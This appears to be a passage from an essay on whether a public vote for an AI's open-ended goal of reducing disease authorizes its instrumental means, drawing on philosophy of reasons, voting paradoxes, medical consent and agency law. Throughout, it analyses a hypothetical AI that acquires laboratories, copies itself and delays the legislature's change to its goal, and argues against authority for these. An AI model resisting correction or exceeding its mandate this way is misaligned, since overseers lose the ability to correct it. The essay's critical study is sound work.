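Recent philosophers have asked where a reason to take the means to an end comes from. White, in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, argues against the view that pursuing an end creates a reason to take the means. If it did, people could give themselves reasons to do quite pointless things by an act of will. A familiar alternative is that the reasons for the end are also reasons for the means.

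This alternative is a problem for the transfer premise. The reason to acquire more laboratories is that disease kills people and laboratories help to prevent it, which was equally true before the vote. An AI that nobody had voted for would have had the same reason to acquire them. But the system had no authority to do so before the vote, so its authority must come from something other than the transfer of reasons.

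Philosophers also disagree about when a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take a means to it. Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020), in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, compare several principles. The most cautious is that a reason to do something is also a reason to take any means necessary for it. Critics object that, on this principle, people with a reason to see a play have a reason to buy a ticket even if they have no intention of going. *Normative Transmission and Necessary Means* responds to this objection. Kiesewetter (2015), in *Instrumental Normativity*, defends a related principle about what people ought to do.

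A more generous principle, Liberal Transmission, gives people a reason for every action that would help them do what they have reason to do for its own sake. Kiesewetter and Gertken think it produces too many reasons. They imagine a president with a mild headache who could take a pill or launch a nuclear missile that would kill him instantly, along with hundreds of thousands of others. Launching the missile would end the headache, so the principle implies he has a reason to launch it.

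The usual reply is that he does have a reason, but other reasons outweigh it so heavily that it would be odd to mention. Kiesewetter and Gertken are not persuaded, though they don't claim to have refuted the principle outright. The reply works even less well for authority. An employee with authority to sign contracts can still bind the company to a foolish one. If the vote had authorized every useful means, the system would still have the right to use a terrible one, however strong the reasons against it.

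Kiesewetter and Gertken suggest that a reason to reach an end is a reason to take *some* means to it, without being a reason for each one. In the old story, a donkey starves between two piles of hay because it has no more reason to eat one than the other. It has a decisive reason to eat a pile of hay, and it could do that by eating either. The disease vote seems best understood in the same way. It would give the system general authority to take steps against disease, so the system would not need a new vote for every experiment. But that authority does not establish a right to any particular step, such as delaying the legislature.

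They also propose that reasons for an end pass to the *optimal* means, where optimal depends on more than effectiveness. A less efficient means may be better overall if the more efficient one would close off a valuable option. Delaying the legislature might be the most effective way to achieve the system's present goal but still a poor means for a public that values being able to choose again.

Permissions raise a similar problem. Rippon points out that "you can have milk or lemon in your tea" permits each, but not both together. He argues that philosophers have been drawn to Liberal Transmission partly because they mistake other sentences containing "or" for sentences of this kind. A ballot that listed several means might permit each in this way, but the disease ballot listed none.

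David Lewis, in *A problem about permission* (1975), showed how hard it is to state what a permission covers. He imagined a master who has ordered a slave to carry rocks every day and to stay away from the master's wine. On Thursday the master permits him not to work on Friday. This presumably doesn't permit the slave to take Saturday off too, or to go near the wine on Friday.

Lewis looked for a rule that would pick out the permitted holidays. If the permission added as little as possible to what was already allowed, the slave would have only one way to spend Friday. If it added the ways of spending Friday most similar to those already allowed, he might have to lift weights, because that resembles carrying rocks. Lewis doubted that proposals like these would lead to a simple general rule, although people usually understand each other's permissions without one. The transfer premise would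 supply a simple rule, that permission to do something is permission to do it in any way that works, but the wine cellar case is a counterexample to it.

### The same powers for every goal

If the transfer premise covers every useful means, convergent subgoals make its consequences much worse. Suppose the voters had chosen another open-ended goal instead of curing cancer, such as building as many miles of railway as possible or keeping as many park benches as possible freshly painted. The same three subgoals would help with either. Because the premise sets no minimum for how useful a means must be, even a slight gain in the chance of success would create a right to use it. Almost every vote for an open-ended goal would therefore give the AI the same sweeping powers.

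Goals can share means without any problem. Permission to run almost any errand, for example, includes permission to walk down the street. But the shared means at issue here have no natural upper limit, and one of them is control over the public's later decisions. If approving an open-ended goal always meant approving these means, voters could not give an AI even a modest open-ended job without also giving it great power.

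Jefferson made a similar objection to the bank. He argued that an ingenious person could present any power as convenient for exercising some listed power, so a test of convenience would "swallow up all the delegated powers" and reduce the Constitution to a single phrase. His point applies even more strongly to convergent subgoals, because seeing how money helps with medical research takes no ingenuity.

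Madison, whose axiom the defender wants to use, also opposed the bank. In his *Speech on the Bank Bill* (1791), he traced the reasoning from the power to borrow money to the accumulation of capital to lend, then to a bank to gather that capital, and finally to a charter and a monopoly for the bank. He warned that linking such remote implications could form a chain reaching "every object of legislation". If the power to borrow let Congress create the ability to lend, the power to tax would let it create the ability to pay taxes, and so regulate agriculture, manufacturing and commerce. Primus cautions in *The Essential Characteristic* that the debate was more complicated than lawyers usually remember, but Madison's warning about chains of implication doesn't depend on how widely his colleagues shared his view of the Constitution.

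Kiesewetter and Gertken discuss a more gruesome chain, in which you have a reason to make your friend happy, a present would make him happy, stealing his money would pay for the present, and killing him would let you steal the money. They break the chain by requiring every means to serve the original end, which killing your friend would not do, because it would not make him happy. This repair is sensible, but it does not stop the disease system. A chain from medicine to laboratories to money to ownership of a profitable bank could meet the requirement at every step, because the bank's profits would help to reduce disease.

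The premise can also authorize both sides of a conflict. If the public approved a disease system and a railway system, each would have a right to the same electricity and a right to keep the other from taking it. If the legislature later adopts a narrower goal for the disease system, the premise authorizes whatever serves the new goal, including ending the delay, but the old vote still authorizes the delay. Hobbes avoided such conflicts by insisting on a single sovereign with indivisible powers, which people do not create by voting on one AI's goal.

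### Giving a task without the means to do it

The defender can still reasonably reply that a mandate is useless without adequate means. Hamilton, writing as Publius, argued in *The Federalist 23* (1787) that people who are expected to achieve an end ought to have the means of achieving it. He held that the dangers to a nation are infinite, so nobody can define in advance the powers its defense will require, and that withholding them would entrust the nation's interests to people unable to manage them. Diseases are unpredictable too, and if the public voted to have an AI system reduce them but allowed it no computers, supplies or staff, the system could not do the job.

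This supports reading the ballot as approving a basic set of means, including running for long enough to do the research, but not the largest possible set. A mandate is still worth having if the system will probably succeed while its operators can stop it, even if preventing a stop would slightly improve its chances. Hamilton wanted the government to have all the powers requisite to the "complete execution of its trust". An open-ended goal is never completely executed, so under his standard a system pursuing one would never have enough power.

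Hamilton was also arguing about what powers the public ought to grant. He was urging people to adopt a constitution that listed the powers to raise armies and build fleets, and he could not simply infer those powers from the need for defense. In the bank debate, Madison accepted that each listed power brings its own necessary means, but denied that Congress gains a new power because the country needs it. He said that if the Constitution had omitted the power to make treaties, people could only have regretted the omission or amended the text, however necessary treaties were.

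Hamilton allowed that the argument can also give people a reason to reject an end. He wrote that if a government could not safely hold the powers its task required, the people should reject the plan, and that if no safe plan was possible, the answer was to "contract our views" and attempt something smaller. Suppose no AI could reduce disease as far as possible unless it could also hold off the legislature. By Hamilton's reasoning, voters unwilling to grant that power would have a good reason to choose a more limited goal.

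## What a vote between goals reveals about means they all share

Voters can follow Hamilton's advice and attempt something smaller only if the ballot offers it. Suppose instead that the ballot offers three open-ended goals, and that a system pursuing any of them would buy whatever facilities it could use, copy itself and delay changes to its goal. Call this set of means M. A little algebra shows that the result of such a vote gives no information about whether the public accepts M. A defender of the disease system therefore couldn't use the result as evidence that the public at least tolerates M.

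### Why the shared means cancels out

Let *v*(goal) be the value a voter places on what a goal would achieve, and let *m* be the value she places on M, which is negative if she objects to it. If every goal brings M, she prefers the disease goal to the railway goal when

*v*(disease) + *m* > *v*(railways) + *m*.

Subtracting *m* from both sides leaves *v*(disease) > *v*(railways), so her ranking of the goals doesn't depend on what she thinks of M. The same is true of every voter. Any voting rule that uses only the rankings will therefore pick the same winner whether the voters love M, hate it or have never heard of it.

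Suppose 100 voters choose between reducing disease, building railways and building houses, each "as far as possible". Reducing disease wins with 45 votes, against 30 for railways and 25 for houses. Before considering M, the means all three goals share, one of the 45 values the goals at 10, 7 and 5. If she dislikes M enough to subtract 4 from each, the values become 6, 3 and 1. If she likes M enough to add 4, they become 14, 11 and 9. She votes for reducing disease in both cases. The other 99 voters' choices don't change either, so the count would be the same whether all 100 opposed M or all 100 favored it.

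The algebra assumes that M is equally welcome or unwelcome under each goal. A voter might object more to a disease system owning every laboratory than to a railway system owning every steelworks, and that could change her vote. The result would then partly reflect which version of M voters thought was worse. But if every voter disliked all three versions more by the same amount, the result would stay the same. Voters who hated M could also stay home, and if most of them favored the disease goal, railways might win. An official would still have to guess why they had stayed home.

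### Adding "no AI" to the ballot

The defender's best reply is to add "no AI" as a fourth option and suppose it is common knowledge that each goal brings M, so that everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A voter who cannot stand M can now vote for "no AI". If she votes for a goal anyway, she has knowingly chosen a package that includes M.

This is a serious reply, because M no longer cancels out. Suppose a voter gives "no AI" a value of 0. The disease goal with M would bring fast progress, which she values at 10, but she values M itself at -4, so the package is worth +6. The disease goal without M would bring slower progress and is worth +8. She would choose the goal without M if she could, but the ballot doesn't offer it, so she votes for the package because she prefers it to no AI.

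Her vote changes only if she objects much more strongly:

| Strength of her objection to M | Disease goal with M | Disease goal without M | Her vote, if she can choose only the package or no AI | Would she strike out M? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9 | +8 | Package | No |
| 4 | +6 | +8 | Package | Yes |
| 12 | −2 | +8 | No AI | Yes |

If half the voters objected as strongly as in the last row, "no AI" could win. For example, if 20 disease voters, 15 railway voters and 15 housing voters switched to it, it would get 50 votes, against 25 for disease, 15 for railways and 10 for housing. The new ballot can therefore reveal very strong opposition to M, but it can't distinguish the first row from the second, because a voter whose objection is between 2 and 10 wants M removed but still votes for the package. If all 100 voters were in the second row for their favorite goals, disease would win with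 45 votes and "no AI" would get none, even though every voter wanted M removed.

A person can still authorize something she would rather leave out. Someone who buys a house with an ugly garage buys the garage too, even if she would have preferred the house without it. If the ballot had said that the system may buy laboratories, copy itself and delay changes to its goal, the winning side could hardly deny having approved those acts. The defender's reply works well for such a ballot, but the disease ballot named only the goal. The defender therefore has to argue that knowing about M made it one of the terms. That is much less plausible, because foreseeing a means is different from authorizing it.

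It also matters that whoever wrote the ballot could have included a better option, the goal without at least part of M. A system can often make good progress while its operators keep the ability to stop it. If the goal were impossible without M, voters could hardly complain that nobody had offered it separately.

Polling on data centers shows how much the available options can matter. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters. When the only alternative was local data centers with no AI-specific rules, respondents preferred banning data centers by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was data centers with guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centers. An official who saw only the first result might conclude that most people opposed data centers as such. The guardrails combined job protections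 with safety and transparency rules, so the survey can't show which of these reduced support for the ban.

### Bundled choices and election mandates

Bundling can mislead even when every issue is on the ballot. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three yes-or-no issues. The example fits the disease system if each issue is whether to ban one of the system's three acts.

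| Voter | Ban buying laboratories? | Ban copying itself? | Ban delaying a new goal? | Choice between all three bans and none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | None |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | None |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | None |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| **Majority** | **Yes, 3–2** | **Yes, 3–2** | **Yes, 3–2** | **None, 3–2** |

Each ban has majority support. But if voters must choose between all three bans and none, and each picks the option that matches their views on more issues, "none" wins. This is the Ostrogorski paradox, in which the winning party disagrees with the majority on most issues. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) notes a stronger version in which the losing party agrees with the majority on every issue, as the losing side does here.

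Voting on each ban separately has its own problem, because all three bans would pass and a majority of voters (1, 2 and 3) would each lose two of the three votes. This is Anscombe's paradox, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. It cannot happen if the majorities on the issues average at least 75%, but here they average 60%.

Real majorities for some limits may be larger. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. That may overstate support, since people tend to agree with statements in polls and the question did not mention any drawbacks. But when every goal on the ballot brings M, even unanimous opposition to M makes no difference, unlike in the paradoxes, where the outcome changes if enough voters change their minds about the issues.

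The political scientist Robert Dahl also doubted what winning politicians read into their victories. *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* (Dahl, 1988) traces the idea of a presidential mandate to Andrew Jackson, who vetoed a bill to renew the charter of a later national bank. The bank became the main issue in the 1832 election, and even some of Jackson's opponents privately thought voters had more or less ratified his policy.

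Dahl accepts that an election gives the winner legal authority and shows which candidate the most voters preferred. A mandate also requires that a majority preferred the winner because of his policies and wanted him to carry them out. Dahl cites Stanley Kelley's study of the landslides of 1964 and 1972, in which no major policy of Lyndon Johnson or Richard Nixon gave more than 21% of respondents a reason to like the candidate or his party.

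Kelley thought surveys could now show why people voted as they did. Dahl replies that careful analysis comes out long after the winner has told the country what the election meant, and may not support the winner's account. Kelley's suggestion would help with M, because people can be asked about M directly in a survey or in one of the public input exercises that developers have held on AI rules. But the evidence about M would then come from the survey rather than the vote, and a survey does not grant anyone authority.

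Dahl's doubts apply less to the disease goal itself. A president campaigns on dozens of policies, but the ballot asked about a single goal. A majority for that goal is therefore good evidence that voters want less disease. M is more like a policy that every candidate shares. Dahl also says that winning gives a president the right to *try* to get his policies adopted by constitutional means, but that no elected leader has a special right to say what an election meant. On similar terms, the disease system could ask the legislature for more laboratories, but it could not cite the vote as a reason to delay the legislature.

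### What voters know about M

The defender's reply also assumed that M was common knowledge, but surveys suggest it is far from that. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, just under half correctly judged whether AI can deceive people, and fewer correctly judged whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Of these, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while about a third disagreed. Voters who believe this have no reason to expect a system to gain resources, preserve itself or resist correction when the ballot includes no instruction to do so.

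Asking voters whether they understand AI wouldn't help much. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 59% of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works. When respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, their average score was 48%, about what they would have got by tossing a coin. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was only 49%.

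The defender could point out that 69.5% of Eom and colleagues' respondents expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended consequences. That expectation is too vague to count as knowledge of M, since a voter might be thinking of a dangerous drug or a leak of medical records. When someone mentions the more specific risk of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways, people do seem to take it seriously. Bryson Gillette found that 64% considered this risk a good reason not to develop AI that performs as well as human experts, although 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop it.

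Experts disagree about M too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, about a tenth of those invited. Of these, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Yet 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, so some evidently expected part of M without knowing the theory. Thirty-five percent, possibly including some of the same people, agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". If specialists are this divided, people designing a ballot can't safely assume that ordinary voters all expect M.

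### Operations, risks and disclosure

If voters learned enough that anyone who thought about the ballot would foresee M, a vote for the goal might seem to cover M as well. Medicine is a hard case for anyone who denies this, because patients routinely consent to things they could not list. A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed has also agreed to the stitches, whether or not she thought about them.

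Consent has limits, though, when a surgeon finds something new while the patient is unconscious, as two Canadian cases show. In *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found a diseased testicle and removed it. The court ruled for the surgeon because the removal was necessary to protect the patient's health and waiting would have been unreasonable. In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a doctor performing a cesarean section found tumors in the patient's uterus and tied her fallopian tubes to spare her the risks of another pregnancy. The court ruled against him because he could have waited and asked her, even though it was convenient to do this during the same operation.

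Both doctors were trying to protect the patient's health, so serving the purpose of the operation was not enough. The judge in *Marshall* also thought that, in an emergency nobody could have anticipated, it is better to leave consent out and say that the surgeon has a duty to act. This exception does not help the disease system much, because its designers can anticipate M and the public is awake and able to answer. MDDUS's *Consent in adults*, advice for British doctors and dentists, adds that emergency treatment should be the option that least restricts the patient's rights and future choices. The delay would fail that test even in an emergency, unless nothing less restrictive would work.

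Doctors also have to tell patients what they are agreeing to. *Decision making and consent* (2020), published by the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, says that doctors must give patients the information they want or need to make a decision. This usually includes what each option would involve, its benefits and risks, and the option of doing nothing. The guidance says that doctors cannot discuss every possible side effect, but should usually mention any risk of serious harm, however unlikely. They should not rely on assumptions about what a patient considers important.

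These rules put the burden of disclosure on the person who knows more, so the defender's point about foreseeability counts against the defender. If the people drafting the ballot could foresee M, they should have disclosed it, and they can't later argue that voters should have worked it out for themselves. Courts have a related worry that legislators may vote for a statute without seeing the consequences of its general wording.

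Disclosing a risk is not the same as asking for permission. Suppose a surgeon warns a patient that an operation on her wrist could damage a nerve, and she signs the form. She has accepted the risk of an accident, but the surgeon may not cut the nerve on purpose to make the operation quicker. Similarly, if a leaflet warned voters that the disease system could resist correction, those who voted yes would have accepted some risk of resistance without giving the system a right to resist. They would give it that right only if the ballot presented resistance as something the system was permitted to do.

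A ballot might not need to describe every permitted act in detail. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* reports an experiment in which people rated, on a seven-point scale, whether a woman had validly consented to donate her eggs to research. The average rating was 6.49 when she had received specific information, 5.79 when it was broad and 4.87 when she had received none. People seem to accept fairly general consent, though they prefer specific consent. This suggests that voters might accept a clause letting the system "acquire research facilities" without a list of buildings, although people's ratings don't settle what makes consent valid.

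### How far consent reaches

The philosopher Tom Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* asks which acts a given consent permits. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of letting a friend stay in your summer house while you are away, and asks whether she may bring her dog. Dougherty argues that consent can cover things that the person giving it did not intend. He therefore rejects the view that the answer depends on what you intended to permit, and also the view that you must have both intended to permit it and successfully communicated that intention to her. In Woodard's example, if you tell your friend to bring her dog because you think it is a golden retriever, but it is a Labrador, she may still bring it.

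This helps the defender a little, because voters could then authorize a means they never thought of. But Dougherty replaces intention with a demanding test of evidence, the Due Diligence Principle, which Ichikawa (2022) sets out in full in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. An act falls within someone's consent only if the available evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that she intended her consent to apply to it, and so does the evidence the other person would have after making the inquiries he ought to make. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what would happen if he misunderstood. For evidence, your friend can consider what guests usually do and what she knows about you, or she can call and ask.

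By this test, the vote to reduce disease covers computers and laboratory supplies, because any reasonable reader would assume voters intended them. It does not cover the delay, because the ballot doesn't mention it, most people say they want to be able to switch powerful AI systems off, and a mistake could do great harm. The system also has little need to ask, since the legislature is already drafting a different goal. Voters could foresee the delay, but that is only weak evidence that they intended to permit it, because people also foresee things they dread. Whether the vote covers buying laboratories is less clear, since a research body might be expected to buy a few, but probably not most of those in the country.

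Ichikawa objects that Dougherty's principle confuses acting without consent with acting carelessly. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor isn't sure she has understood. According to the principle, the biopsy is outside her consent until the doctor has better evidence, even if she meant to agree to it. Ichikawa thinks it more natural to say that she did consent, and that a doctor who went ahead without checking would be careless. The difference could matter when assigning blame after the system had made its second copy, but on either view the system should have checked first.

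Woodard's more practical worry is that people will often disagree about which evidence is relevant and which interpretations are reasonable. This is especially troubling if the disease system interprets its own mandate. The obvious remedy is to ask the public, but a referendum takes much longer than the phone call in the dog example.

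## Acts incidental to a task: how agency law fills gaps in instructions

People who hire someone to act for them don't want to be consulted about every step. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, deals with this through implied authority, which nobody stated but a reasonable agent would infer from the task and its context. According to a business-law text from Lumen Learning, if agents could do only what their instructions spelled out, writing the instructions would take too much effort, and third parties would be reluctant to deal with the agents.

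In agency law, the agent acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. A public vote doesn't by itself make the disease system the public's agent. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, DeMott discusses *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), in which the sponsors of a successful California ballot initiative wanted to defend it in federal court after state officials declined to. The US Supreme Court held that the sponsors were not agents of the state or its citizens, because they owed California no duty of loyalty and neither the state nor its citizens controlled how they ran the case. The disease system is comparable to an agent only if someone can direct it on the public's behalf. Suppose a health ministry does this and, like any principal, can give the system instructions or withdraw its authority.

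### What a reasonable agent would understand

The usual American statement of the rule is section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that is not binding but that courts and legislatures often follow. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces the section for law students. It can be applied in three steps:

1. Look at what the principal communicated. The agent may do whatever the principal's words or conduct designate or imply.
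2. Add any acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives".
3. Interpret the instructions and the objectives as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding what to do. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the instructions in context.

A driver who has to take a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense, even if nobody mentioned gasoline. The driver may not sell a house, because no reasonable person would think that delivering a package involves selling one. A mechanic who has agreed to fix your brakes may choose the socket wrench and order parts, but may not open a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Even though the laboratory might lead to better brakes, it is outside the mechanic's authority because you asked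 for a repair.

In the casebook's most useful example for the disease ballot, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase agreement. But the seller bullied Paul in junior high school and has added a clause that would send any claims about the bullying to private arbitration instead of a court. Adam has no authority to accept that clause. Even if the seller refused to sell without it, so that Adam had to sign to get these books from this seller, a reasonable person wouldn't think Paul's request for books let Adam give up an unrelated legal right. Open Casebook takes the example from *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018). In that case, a tax and estate planning attorney signed an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form, and the court held that the attorney had no authority to sign it.

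This rule is broader than Jefferson's test for the national bank because it covers incidental acts as well as indispensable ones. But an act is not authorized just because it is useful, and even a necessary act can fall outside the agent's authority if it gives away something the principal never agreed to risk.

The rule about known meanings also limits how literally an agent can read its instructions. If a capable AI's surveys showed that nearly all voters took "as far as possible" to mean "as well as you can with the money we give you", it could not reasonably claim authority under a more literal reading. But voters may have meant different things, and the AI would then have to consider how a reasonable person would understand the ballot.

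### Loyalty as a limit without a list

Suppose you send an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000. The agent could buy them, bill you for $10,000 and keep the difference. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, use this example to explain the duty of loyalty, which requires agents to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. In theory, because of this duty, you don't have to forbid such tricks in advance or list everything the agent may and may not do.

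DeMott identifies four duties of loyalty. An agent may not use the position to gain a material benefit from a third party, represent the other side in dealings with the principal, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. These duties would not obviously stop the disease system from buying laboratories. If the public owned the laboratories and every dollar went to research, the system would keep nothing for itself.

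The general duty is more promising, because an agent owes loyalty to the principal and not to a goal. The public that wants less disease also pays taxes, works in laboratories and sends its children to school. A purchasing manager who emptied the company's pension fund to secure a cheap supply of steel would meet a purchasing goal at the company's expense. DeMott adds that agents should use the duty of loyalty as the standard for interpreting their instructions. A loyal AI system with the goal of reducing disease would therefore interpret that goal in light of the other things the public plainly cares about.

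Loyalty does limit the system, but imprecisely. It rules out emptying the treasury but gives much less help with a 2% rise in the health budget. To judge that rise, the system would have to decide how much extra tax a given reduction in disease is worth, which is one of the trade-offs the ballot left out.

A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but only under strict conditions. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose every material fact that it knows or should know would affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that someone could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the work. A ballot that named only a goal would not meet these conditions. Before doing something disloyal, such as outbidding the public's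 own hospitals for nurses, the disease system would have to explain the plan and ask for consent.

### Powers that a general grant leaves out

Some acts are so risky that lawmakers require explicit permission for them instead of letting it be inferred. A power of attorney is a document that lets one person manage another's property or affairs, often in case the owner becomes too ill. Section 201 of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute for American states drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, lists acts that an agent may perform only if the document expressly grants the power. They include making gifts, creating or revoking a trust, changing who will receive the proceeds of an account or policy, and delegating the agent's authority to someone else.

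These restrictions apply however broad the rest of the document is. If a woman gives her nephew authority to do "all acts" that she could do herself, he may sell her shares and run her business, but he may not give away her car. Even an express power to make gifts normally doesn't let him make gifts to himself, because an agent who isn't the owner's ancestor, spouse or descendant needs further permission for that.

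According to the official comments, the listed acts could use up the owner's property or upset her plans for who inherits it, but they may also be necessary to carry out her objectives. Even if a gift were the best way to achieve what she wants for her family, her nephew would still need an express grant to make it. For these acts, the drafters therefore rejected the idea that authority to pursue an end includes authority to take the necessary means.

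Many practitioners agreed with them about gifts. Before drafting the Act, an editorial board surveyed lawyers who specialized in estates and elder law and received 371 replies from 44 jurisdictions. More than 70% thought the power to make gifts should have to be stated expressly.

New Hampshire goes further. The New Hampshire Revised Statutes' *Authority That Requires Specific Grant; Grant of General Authority* (2022) requires an additional express grant or a court's approval before an agent with a power to make gifts can make one so large that the owner would have to rely on public assistance or charity for her care. An agent's authority can therefore depend on the size of an act as well as its kind.

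The Act covers private powers of attorney, so it does not bind a public or its AI, and its list of exceptions does not include buying laboratories. But it shows that a legal system can give agents broad implied authority for ordinary business and still keep a short list of exceptions. One exception closely fits AI systems: an agent may not delegate its authority without express permission. The disease system would be delegating its authority if it set up a thousand other AI agents and gave each of them its spending powers.

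### From the budget to the market

The disease system's possible purchases range from the routine to the extraordinary. Suppose the ministry has given it $50 million for its first year.

Spending that money on drug trials and laboratory supplies is the easy case, because the budget is close to an express instruction. The budget's limit is also part of that instruction. Riedl and Desai describe an agent who may spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. Choosing a $95 courier over the $75 postal service would probably be reasonable if the mail had been unreliable. If the agent spent $150 without the authority to do so, it would owe the principal the extra $50.

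Renting more computing power is like buying gasoline, if the system needs it for research and stays within its budget. But even small purchases can become difficult when conditions change. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. They point out that an agent sent for groceries just after a bird flu outbreak would have to weigh paying a high price for eggs against coming home without them. The disease system would face the same problem if the price of computing tripled halfway through a trial.

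It is unclear whether implied authority covers buying a supplier. Suppose the only company that makes an enzyme needed for a large cancer trial is about to close. Buying it for $20 million looks necessary, because that might be the only way to save the trial. But the public would then own a business with debts, employees and other customers. A reasonable agent would probably ask the ministry first if there was time, and might buy the company if there wasn't. The case for implied authority would be much weaker if the company was healthy and the system was buying it only to get enzymes 3% cheaper.

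Taking control of the whole market for laboratory supplies is not incidental on any ordinary reading. It would let the system decide which other researchers could work and what hospitals paid, and nobody would infer that power from an instruction to reduce disease. Like Adam with the arbitration clause, the system would be disposing of something the public had not put at stake, here the public's ability to get medical research from anyone else.

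Which acts count as incidental depends on the objective, and an open-ended objective widens the range. The driver's authority to buy gasoline ends when the package arrives, and the mechanic has no use for a research laboratory once the brakes work. But if you had asked the mechanic to make your car stop in as short a distance as possible, whatever it took, a laboratory would be easier to justify, and the mechanic could always find one more thing to try.

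A system could also reach extraordinary purchases through a series of ordinary-looking ones. If its first purchase costs $1 million and each later one costs 20% more than the last, the twenty-first costs about $38 million. Section 2.02 partly addresses this, because an agent has to infer the principal's objectives from the circumstances that created the agency. Each purchase should therefore be compared with what the public and ministry had in mind at the start, when nobody was discussing $38 million acquisitions, rather than with the previous purchase. The American Law Institute also recognizes that an agent's authority ends once circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree. These rules would stop the series somewhere, but reasonable people could disagree about whether that was at $3 million or $30 million.

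### Whether an AI can be an agent in this sense

Riedl and Desai argue that agency law is a useful guide for AI because programmers can't write down every constraint they want a system to respect, just as principals can't list every limit on their agents. In law, implied authority fills this gap, and AI developers try to fill it with value alignment, which means training a system to act according to people's values. Riedl and Desai think this training makes language models better at working out what a request left unsaid.

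Riedl and Desai also think it leaves out loyalty. Suppose a shopper asks an AI agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and pays $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the second seller. The shopper got what she asked for at an acceptable price and may never learn about the cheaper offer, but a human agent who did this would be disloyal. Riedl and Desai want developers to add loyalty to the values they train for, along with disclosure of whom the agent represents.

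They are writing about online shopping, where other safeguards exist. A bank can decline a payment, or reverse it if the agent bought the wrong thing. Reversing the purchase of a chain of laboratories would be much harder after a year of new contracts and layoffs.

Agency law may still be useful for AI systems even though they are not legal persons. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper, points out that AI systems can't make agreements, hold property or lose a license. But Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On this view, the company that provides an AI agent holds the authority and can exceed it. For the disease system, a court could ask whether its operator had stayed within the mandate, without deciding whether the software was a person.

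Wu is commenting on a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose browser agent shops on Amazon for its users. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, but an appeals court vacated the order in August, holding that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity, rather than the user, was accessing its computers. Wu proposes that courts presume an agent has its user's access rights as long as it is acting for the user and not the provider. That is a sensible test for identifying a company that uses a shopper's login for its own projects. It would not restrain the disease system, which could buy most of the country's laboratories while still acting for the public. Any limit on those purchases would have to come from Wu's other condition, that the agent's acts be necessary or incidental to the task.

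Liability raises a more serious problem, because human agents stay within their authority partly to avoid having to pay damages. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a homeowner who tells a real estate agent to describe a house with a crack in it as "well-maintained". A human agent thinks about losing her license or being sued, and refuses. A model without safety rules writes the description. The paper adds that a model *with* such rules also refuses, so an agent can be restrained without deterrence. But that restraint depends on whether the developers wrote good rules and whether training made the model follow them.

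The law can still make the operator pay, so the operator has a reason to build a more careful system. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives reasons to doubt that this will work reliably. Operators can limit their duties through terms of service or respond to the threat of lawsuits by discarding records, and even well-meaning operators don't fully understand how their models behave. As a public body, the ministry would have more bargaining power than an ordinary customer, so it could at least refuse bad terms and insist on complete records.

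The paper also argues that an AI agent's loyalty is inevitably divided, because the companies that train, host and adapt a model all give it instructions before the user does. The disease system might have to follow its developer's rules, the ministry's orders and the ballot at once. This need not be bad, since a developer's rule against large unapproved purchases would protect the public even if the system read the ballot as favoring them.

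### The vase in the robot's path

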